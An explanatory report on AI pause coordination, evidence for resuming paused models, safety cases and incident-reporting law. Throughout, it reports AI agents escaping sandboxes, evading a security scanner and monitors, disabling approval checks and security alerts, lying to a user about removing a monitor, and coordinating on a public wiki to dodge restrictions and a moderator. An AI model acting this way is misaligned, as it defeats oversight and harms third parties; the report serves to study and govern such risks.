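A company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. Suppose two companies each value pausing together at 8 points and both continuing at 5. If only one pauses, it gets 2 and the other gets 10. Each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and end up with 5 instead of 8.

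An agreement with a penalty can change this. If a company loses 4 points for breaking an agreed pause, it gets 6 points instead of 10 by continuing alone, and would do better to pause with the other company. But it loses those points only if somebody catches it. At a 40% chance of detection, the average penalty is 1.6 points, so a company that continues alone still gets 8.4 on average. The chance of detection has to exceed 50% before keeping the agreement is the better choice.

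This helps explain why Anthropic wants any coordinated slowdown to be verifiable. Anthropic distinguishes between one company's decisions to put safety ahead of speed and an industry-wide process that stops companies from racing each other. It wants that process as soon as possible and says government has to be involved. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI has also written that the industry can't responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

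So far, the public commitments are weaker than that language. In August, Axios reported that the frontier companies had signed a letter on "pacing" AI development, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic says its signatories were some senior leaders and many employees. Their signatures show what they want but don't commit the company to a particular pause.

A private agreement could also be illegal, because competition law generally limits what rivals may agree about holding back products. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and that Sam Altman's support for the call helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A government could order or approve a pause instead. Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and invited Altman to join the request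 if he meant what he said about slowing down. A court order against one company would bind it more firmly than a promise, but would leave its competitors free to continue.

President Trump opposes a general slowdown. In September he said the US would not be "putting on brakes", and that those who wanted it to slow down were trying to stop its progress because it was leading China. He considers fears about AI overblown, although he had just agreed with President Xi to share information on the technology's dangers. His argument about China is strongest against a long pause that only American companies observe. It is weaker against a two-week pause after an escape, and might not apply at all if Chinese developers also paused.

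Other critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. Hindustan Times describes their calls to slow down as part of "months of Silicon Valley theatre" and says they never seem to follow through. That is too harsh on companies that gave up models and weeks of training. But a company that really wants its competitors to slow down could make its own pauses easier to check, for example by publishing which work it has stopped and letting outsiders confirm it.

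The word "pause" would also need a common definition, because two companies could each announce a two-week pause and stop very different amounts of work. OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while its September pause covered training, testing and most tool use for its most capable models.

Pauses tied to a specific incident may be an easier place to begin. OpenAI's disclosure in July had already prompted Anthropic to search its old tests. Developers could agree that when one of them reports an escape, the others will stop the same kind of test until they have checked their own sandboxes and recent records. If the check takes everyone three days, no company gains much of a lead, though such pauses would do little to slow the race to build more capable models.

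## Deciding when to resume

Before a paused agent, training run or model resumes, somebody has to show that the risk has become acceptable, because a pause gives people time to fix a fault but doesn't prove that they fixed it. The evidence should convince people who didn't make the fix and don't need the work finished.

### Three claims to check

The case for resuming can rest on up to three claims, and evidence for one may do little to support the others.

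| Claim | Evidence in the credential case | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The hole is closed | The old password no longer works, and a search of the project's folders finds no others | The agent finds a credential somewhere that nobody searched |
| The model behaves differently | The retrained model repeats the task 300 times without using the password | It takes another shortcut in another task |
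| The monitor would catch a recurrence in time | Testers stage an attempt to copy a password, and the monitor blocks it | The agent copies a password in several harmless-looking steps |

Suppose a model causes 100 harmful actions a day. Repairs remove 90% of its opportunities, retraining makes it 80% less likely to take the ones that remain, and a monitor stops 90% of the attempts it still makes. This leaves 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.2 harmful actions a day, or one every five days. Any one of these measures alone would leave at least 10 a day. But the multiplication assumes that the measures fail independently, and an agent persistent enough to find an opportunity the repairs missed may also be better than average at getting past the monitor.

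How much evidence each claim needs depends on what is restarting. If a badly worded instruction misled one agent, rewording it may be enough. For frontier models, OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. Once people use the model for practical work, OpenAI relies more on alignment and system-level controls. This shift makes sense because an agent that answers customers' email can't do its job in a sealed environment.

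A programmer can usually judge the evidence for restarting an agent confined to their own project. If the agent can act beyond that project, the people outside it who approve the restart should see the failed tests as well as the successful ones. OpenAI's decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" by its internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. The word "may" leaves it unclear which restarts are reviewed.

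### How OpenAI restored its long-running model

The most complete public account of a model's withdrawal and return concerns the long-running model that OpenAI suspended after it got round a security scanner and escaped its sandbox. A limited number of employees were using the general-purpose model, best known for disproving Erdős's unit distance conjecture, under monitoring when the problems appeared. OpenAI's existing tests had missed them.

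After pausing access, OpenAI made four changes:

1. It turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations, designed to provoke similar behaviour over sessions as long as those in real use.
2. It trained the model further. OpenAI had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, and training this ability kept the model within its instructions for longer.
3. It added the monitor that reads whole sessions and can pause them.
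4. It gave users a better view of what the model had done and when the monitor had intervened.

OpenAI then reconstructed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran the model in them with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged that those they missed were all low-severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

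The replay mainly tested the monitor. OpenAI said that progress on the new evaluations had led the model itself to behave more safely in real use, but it gave no figures. It also didn't say whether it had fixed the sandbox weakness that the model had spent an hour finding.

OpenAI did not publish how many cases there were, how often the model misbehaved in them, or what share of its unwanted actions the old and new safeguards caught. "Considerably more" could mean 9 out of 10 instead of 3, or 60 out of 100 instead of 30. OpenAI also named no outside reviewer, so perhaps only its own staff judged how serious the misses were.

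Reviewers should recheck those severity ratings. In one missed case, the model started another coding agent with its approval checks switched off, although it could have done the job with them on. No harm followed, but there would have been fewer safeguards against a later mistake by the second agent. Another miss was the command to kill every process the model could reach, which failed only because it timed out. A reviewer should rate a missed action by the harm it could plausibly have done, since the same action may succeed next time.

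OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less. Each adjustment changes the system the replay tested, so the company should repeat the replay whenever it loosens the monitor.

The sequence was sensible. OpenAI limited access from the start, stopped when it saw a problem, and brought the model back to a limited group. But an outsider can't tell from the published results how much safer the model had become.

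### What 300 clean replays can show

Suppose a developer replays past failures 300 times and the model never repeats the behaviour. If the true chance of a recurrence is p in each replay, and the replays are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with this result makes that chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

If an event never occurs in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An agent that doesn't repeat the flagged action in 300 replays could therefore still repeat it in 1% of similar situations. If a company's agents meet such a situation 1,000 times a day, that could mean 10 recurrences a day.

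To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the developer would need 30,000 clean replays. If each takes ten hours and the developer can run 1,000 at once, they would take about 12 days. A single recurrence in the original 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the developer shouldn't discard that run as an accident.

A clean result also doesn't prove that the repair worked. OpenAI notes that a replay may not reproduce the original action, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. An unrepaired model that misbehaves in only 0.5% of replays would have a 22% chance of passing all 300. The developer should therefore replay the old version too. If the old version misbehaves in 60 of 300 replays and the new one in none, something has clearly changed.

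Choosing the replays from past failures weakens the 1% bound further, for two reasons. First, the developer has probably used the same failures to train the model or improve the monitor, so the model may pass these replays and still fail in new situations. Second, 300 replays of 10 incidents contain only 10 different situations. If the model passes all 10, it could still fail in up to about 26% of such situations. Even that bound assumes the 10 are a random sample, when they are only the incidents that people happened to notice.

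Past failures are worth replaying, because a model that repeats one isn't ready to resume work. A developer with 30 known incidents could use 20 to guide the repair and keep the other 10 for the final test. The developer should also write new cases with the same underlying problem, such as an impossible task, but with different tools and a different possible workaround.

The model may also recognise a replay as a test. If it recognises 240 of the 300 and behaves well in those regardless of what it would do in real work, only 60 replays are informative and the bound rises to about 5%. If it recognises all of them, the developer learns almost nothing about real use. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, as it may have done in Anthropic's simulations. A developer therefore needs to measure how often the model recognises its tests. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends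 setting thresholds for this rate that would block further progress.

### Returning one workload at a time

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had to decide when to resume many different jobs. It had already restarted its hacking tests too early that month, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the attack, but the agents combined previously unknown flaws in a service they could reach from inside the sandbox.

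OpenAI resumed more slowly the second time. It first put the affected code-running jobs in stronger sandboxes and cut off all their outgoing network connections. It then considered each workload separately, setting conditions for its environment, network access, instructions, monitoring and review. It kept ExploitGym off and didn't automatically clear even lower-risk hacking tests to resume.

The new security standard addressed what had gone wrong in July. OpenAI designed the network controls so that an agent can't reach the internet just by taking over one job or supporting service. Work involving Astra or hacking had to meet the strictest requirements. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads had yet to move to the new systems.

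A staged return limits the damage if the evidence is wrong, and it can provide better evidence than a replay because the agents are doing real work. Suppose the company with a million sessions a day first restores 1% of them. After one day, or 10,000 sessions, with no recurrence, the upper bound on the recurrence rate is 0.03%, which would still allow 300 recurrences a day at full scale. After ten clean days, the bound falls to 30 a day. These figures count only recurrences that somebody would notice. If the monitor catches only half of all recurrences, both bounds double.

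Resuming in small stages can miss problems. OpenAI had found that severe unauthorised communication between agents became more common as a training run went on, so a short run might look safe even if a longer one would be unsafe. The staged return also didn't prevent the escape of 20 September, which used a different gap.

US guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA calls for organisations to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume, not just restore the controls that failed. The agencies also advise organisations to expect agents to find flaws and misconfigurations often, and to have both people and AI systems attack new controls (red-teaming) before relying on them.

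OpenAI did this before it resumed frontier training on 1 October. Its teams of agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate across barriers, The Tribune reports. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A company that had installed every official update would still have had the flaw.

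Finding so many flaws was a good reason to delay the restart, and repairing them was an improvement, but it is harder to know how many remain. Suppose one red team finds 12 flaws and a second, working separately, finds 10, including 6 that the first team found. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which would make the total about 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about 4. More than 4 probably remain, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

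The Tribune reports that OpenAI concluded only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. Agents might still get online by a difficult route, or by an easy one that a monitor would notice. Restarting on that basis depends on the monitor working and on someone stopping the run promptly, which did not happen on 20 September.

Red-teaming with agents can itself cause an incident, since an agent that succeeds may reach the real internet. The US agencies therefore recommend it only where actions outside the exercise couldn't harm critical systems. Containment also needs regular retesting after the restart because, as OpenAI points out, several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can together create a new gap.

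### Making a safety case

A safety case brings this evidence together in one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice came from industries where failures can kill people.

In the credential example, the main claim might be that the coding agent can safely repair tests in one project, using only credentials issued for that work. The document would support this claim with the evidence in the table above, explain why that evidence is sufficient, and list its assumptions. One assumption might be that the project holds no customer data. If customer data is added later, the argument no longer applies, and the agent should stop until someone has revised it.

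A safety case is more demanding than a checklist. A team could truthfully tick "monitor installed" and "replay passed" even if the monitor couldn't read half the sessions and the replay contained only five cases. In a safety case, the team has to explain why those results make the agent safe enough, which gives a reviewer a specific argument to challenge.

On 29 September 2026, two days before it resumed frontier training, OpenAI published guidelines for building such cases for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express describes three parts, which closely match the three claims about resuming:

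- For alignment, agents and people review the training tasks, and graders penalise attempts to exploit them.
- For containment, developers attack the sandboxes with versions of the model saved during the training run, after checking that this is safe.
- For monitoring, a live system catches as much misbehaviour as possible, alerts someone on call and automatically pauses the affected run before it causes harm.

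OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star", so they were a goal rather than a binding condition for every run. It also acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. Unlike an aircraft engineer, who can measure when a part fails, an AI developer may not know which new behaviour to test for.

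The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company, so they would not have applied to the return of the long-running model, whose failures appeared while employees were using it. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had also introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public use.

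In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure that the September proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. OpenAI cited security testing, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems as its reasons for restarting on 1 October. These support the claims about containment and monitoring, but not the claim that its models had become less likely to try to escape.

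A developer that writes its own safety case may also look mainly for evidence that supports it. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A few weeks without incident after a model returns to use could encourage the same assumption. An independent reviewer should therefore try to refute the safety case, with enough access to run new tests. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027. It could set rules for such reviews, but it would have to show that it was independent of the developers that founded it.

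OpenAI has also proposed that the whole industry make this kind of argument before building more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Common benchmarks would draw partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity could help decide when a developer needs to make a new safety case, because models that predict text better are usually more capable. It doesn't measure whether a monitor would catch those models misbehaving, so developers would still have to test that separately.

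## Reporting to those affected, to governments and to the public

When an agent gets past a limit, its developer may be the only one who knows. The owner of a system the agent entered needs to know so that they can protect the system. Governments need the information to see how often agents get past limits, and other developers need it to check whether their own agents could do the same.

### What each audience needs

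In the credential case, the coding agent logged in to another service and created an access key. The service's owner needs to know which account the agent used, when it logged in, and that the key exists. The owner can cancel the key without knowing why the agent made it, so the first notice can be three sentences long and go out within the hour.

According to National Law Review, the US guidance of October 2026 recommends notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target. If an agent goes through a small company's server to reach a bank, the small company also has to deal with a break-in. The guidance also recommends giving timelines and transcripts to the affected parties' responders.

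A government has to compare reports from many companies. Eurasia Review proposes a short standard record for this. It would cover the agent's task and tools, what the agent did beyond the task, the evidence for classifying the event, how people detected and contained it, any effect on outsiders, and the conditions under which work resumed. It would also separate what investigators observed from what they think the agent intended. Without a shared format, one company may call an event a safety anomaly while another calls a similar one a cyber incident, and nobody can count them together. ExecutiveGov reported that participants in a NIST workshop also asked for common formats.

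The public and other developers mostly need to know what failed and what fixed it, and can usually do without the transcripts. Slides from the same workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), treat this exchange of lessons as a continuous activity among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting, by contrast, is formal and usually goes one way, from a company to an authority. The slides warn against information-sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a reporting duty, presumably because companies would then share less.

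### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents", which California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) divides into four categories:

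1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
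4. A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception doesn't count.

The developer has 15 days after discovering the incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the law's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must give the legislature and governor an anonymised summary each year. Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal on the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million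 that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories of incident as California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe it has, so a company can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal finding. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Penalties for large developers reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

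*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. The two states' shared wording supports this.

In the European Union, the AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act requires a report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report:

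- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm

A bill before the US Senate, S. 5601, would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report within 72 hours anything that presents an acute national security risk. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover companies that have at least $100 million in Defense Department contracts for AI and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill on 29 September 2026, and neither chamber has passed it.

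The reporting sections of the California and New York laws don't require a developer to tell a system's owner that the developer's agent entered the system. Other laws may, for example if the agent exposed people's personal data. The deadlines in both laws start only when the developer discovers the incident or has reason to believe it happened, so a developer that monitors its agents badly can still meet them. According to TechRadar, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and nobody detected it for 72 days. If a 72-hour rule had applied, the deadline would have fallen about 75 days after the tip was sent.

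### One blocked escape under each set of rules

Suppose a developer is using an agent for in-house coding work, and the agent tries to connect to the internet from a sealed sandbox. A synchronous monitor blocks the command, so nothing leaves the sandbox and nobody is hurt.

| Rules | Status | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | No, unless the agent deceived the developer and the attempt showed a materially increased catastrophic risk |
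| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from 1 January 2027 | The same |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duty since August 2025; the code is voluntary | No, because none of the listed harms occurred |
| S. 5601 | Proposed | Perhaps, if a covered supplier's agent posed an acute national security risk |
| US guidance of October 2026 | Voluntary | No, but it asks developers to share near-misses with NIST and the NSA |

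A state office might still learn of the attempt indirectly. Both states require large developers to submit summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. A developer could mention the blocked escape in a summary, but the laws largely let the developer decide what the assessment contains.

The answer could change if the agent had disguised the command as a harmless test to get it past the monitor. That would look like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring during ordinary work. The developer would still have to decide whether it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. One disguised connection attempt might not, but it probably would if the agent was trying to copy its own weights.

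The two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, which The Vanguard USA describes as internal, show how hard this category is to apply. In one, the Astra agent lied to a user about removing a monitor. The lie was arguably aimed at the developer if the user was an OpenAI employee, but not if the user was a customer. In the other, an agent silenced OpenAI's security alerts, which subverted monitoring but may not have involved deception. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether either case fits the category, and about whether either showed a catastrophic risk.

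Even a successful escape can fall outside the state laws. If a model copied its weights to a computer outside the company and nobody was injured, the first and third categories wouldn't apply. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face either. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

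Legislators left this gap partly on purpose. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, as one of many changes to address opposition. There is also a practical case for the narrower categories, because harm is easier to define than a near miss and a small state office could not study every serious case. The company with a million sessions a day would correctly flag about 3,300 of them a year.

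A register of only harmful incidents will miss most of the useful evidence. If one escape attempt in 100 causes reportable harm, there is about a 60% chance that 50 attempts will produce no report. The office would then see nothing wrong until agents had become much more dangerous or numerous. A better threshold would depend on what the agent tried to do and how many safeguards it got past. For example, a company could keep an attempt to reach the internet in its own records if one filter stopped it, but would have to report the attempt if the agent got past two safeguards before the last one stopped it.

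### The Australian portal and the German wiki

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September. According to TechRadar, the portal was the one Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government was told 84 days after the agent gained access.

The 84 days include two failures. OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to discover the access, which was a failure of monitoring. It then waited between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. A company needs some time to confirm that its agent was responsible, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning while it checked.

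The agency could have lost evidence because of the delay. The access took place around 18 June. If the portal kept its logs for 90 days, the relevant ones would have lasted until 16 September, six days after OpenAI's notice, but if it kept them for only 60 days, they would have been gone before the notice arrived. The agency might then have had to rely on OpenAI's account of what the agent did.

The TechRadar article, by Mitiga's co-founder, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 such incidents between July and October, and that about half reached an outside party. He thinks the true number is over 80. His company sells security services and he doesn't explain how he counted, but the developers' figure is also hard to check without a common definition of an incident.

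The second dispute concerns DSEWiki, a dormant German-language wiki for programmers. From May 2026, OpenAI agents working on timed research tasks used it to exchange answers and tips, although they were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. According to the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), a moderator began removing the agents' pages on 2 June. Two weeks later, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they created backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The activity stopped on 22 June but returned briefly in early July.

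OpenAI left the wiki out of its August technical report on the Hugging Face attack. Four outside researchers, who had been searching the internet for traces of AI agents, disclosed the wiki on 4 September. Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks and kept it quiet. Citing four unnamed people, Reuters also reported that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to investigate the wider pattern. OpenAI replied that it was false to claim its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Willison described this as a narrow denial.

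eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) gives OpenAI's explanation for treating the two cases differently. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident because it had affected the security of OpenAI and others, and disclosed its role the next day. It treated the wiki case as misalignment similar to behaviour it had already disclosed. It pointed out that the industry has no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour that isn't a conventional breach. OpenAI accepted that its disclosure practices needed to expand and promised a framework within weeks.

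The distinction is reasonable for deciding which team should handle a case, but it is a poor reason not to tell the wiki's moderator, who had spent weeks cleaning up after an unknown visitor. The omission also made the technical report less informative. Agents had begun building a message board on one of OpenAI's own servers in May, the same month others started using the wiki. A reader who knew about both would have had more reason to suspect the models' general behavior rather than one badly protected server.

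The charge of a deliberate cover-up is harder to judge. It rests on anonymous sources, and Willison thought hiding the incident would have made no sense because the evidence was on public websites. A company can also stay silent because nobody is responsible for disclosing incidents. National Law Review advises companies to run incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve the legal protections that keep some documents out of court. This ordinary legal advice can leave a company with less to share.

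OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the wiki, which visitors could edit and held nothing confidential. California would also still need to require developers to report what the monitoring finds.

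### Whether to disclose early

Early disclosure lets affected people protect themselves and lets other developers look for the same fault. It is most valuable to people who have no other way of finding out about the incident. Participants in the NIST workshop wanted contracts with AI vendors to cover incident notification. This would help a developer's customers, but not people who have no contract with the developer, such as the owner of a wiki that agents happen to find.

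Disclosure can expose weaknesses before anyone has fixed them. The outside report on the German wiki reproduced some of the agents' advice to each other on getting round restrictions, which could help attackers or other agents. This is a good reason to withhold technical details from the public until a repair is available, but the owner of the affected system needs those details to make the repair. Eurasia Review suggests confidential technical reports for regulators and affected operators, and public summaries that describe the scope, the consequences and the steps taken.

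Early accounts are also often wrong. Anthropic first described its models' break-ins as closer to operational failures, and later withdrew that explanation. The NIST workshop slides warn against reporting deadlines that don't allow for thorough analysis. But a company can report what happened before it knows why. Both state laws require only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later. New York's 72-hour deadline leaves enough time to report those four facts, though not to explain the agent's motive.

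The objection that disclosure makes honest companies look worse is harder to answer. Two developers' agents might each cause 20 incidents a year. If the first developer monitors carefully and discloses 18, while the second finds and discloses 5, newspapers and customers may conclude that the second is safer. Publishing how many sessions each company monitored would help readers compare them, but few headlines would include that figure.

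A company's incentive to stay silent about an incident depends on the chance of exposure. If disclosing the incident costs $2 million in lost business, and being caught hiding it costs $10 million, silence costs less on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. Outsiders could find the German wiki because the pages were public. They have almost no chance of finding an escape attempt that a monitor blocked inside the company, so near-misses are the safest incidents to hide. Developers will probably report few of them unless the law requires reporting or protects those who report.

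Smaller developers may not be able to afford the staff and equipment needed for secure logs, independent evaluation and careful reports. Eurasia Review recommends common templates, shared testing facilities and narrow disclosure rules to reduce this burden.

These objections don't apply equally to all three audiences. A developer can warn affected parties within hours, send the government basic facts within three days, and publish a fuller account once the details are no longer dangerous to reveal. It should set a publication date in advance, because otherwise an unfinished investigation can delay publication indefinitely.

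### How far aviation is a useful model

People who want protected near-miss reporting for AI usually point to aviation. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood when they were cleared to descend and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots.

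The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. The regulator generally can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, and may waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

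A reporting system like aviation's could spread warnings about sandbox flaws and misleading test instructions, which different AI developers probably share. However, aviation's system protects individuals who report mistakes they saw or made, while AI companies report on themselves. The closest equivalent to a pilot is an employee who reads the monitor's alerts. SB 53 protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but a blocked escape attempt may not meet that standard. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, but legislators removed them.

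Anonymity would be much weaker than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and a single sentence about an unreleased model with unusual abilities might identify its owner. The yearly summaries in California and New York will have the same problem. If only three companies report incidents, the state may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep them anonymous. An AI scheme would therefore have to rely on limiting how regulators and courts could use a report.

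Those limits would need exceptions. A developer that runs a hacking test without a monitor has made a choice, perhaps to save money, unlike a pilot who misreads an altitude by accident. If reporting the resulting near-miss excused that choice, companies could keep taking the same risk and reporting it. The law could instead protect the report itself but let regulators penalise the conduct using other evidence.

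Aviation also has an independent agency that must investigate accidents, so its voluntary reporting system only has to collect events short of an accident. Frontier AI has no equivalent agency, and its mandatory reporting rules don't cover events as serious as the break-in at Hugging Face. The companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to use a voluntary scheme, so it could not make up for these gaps.
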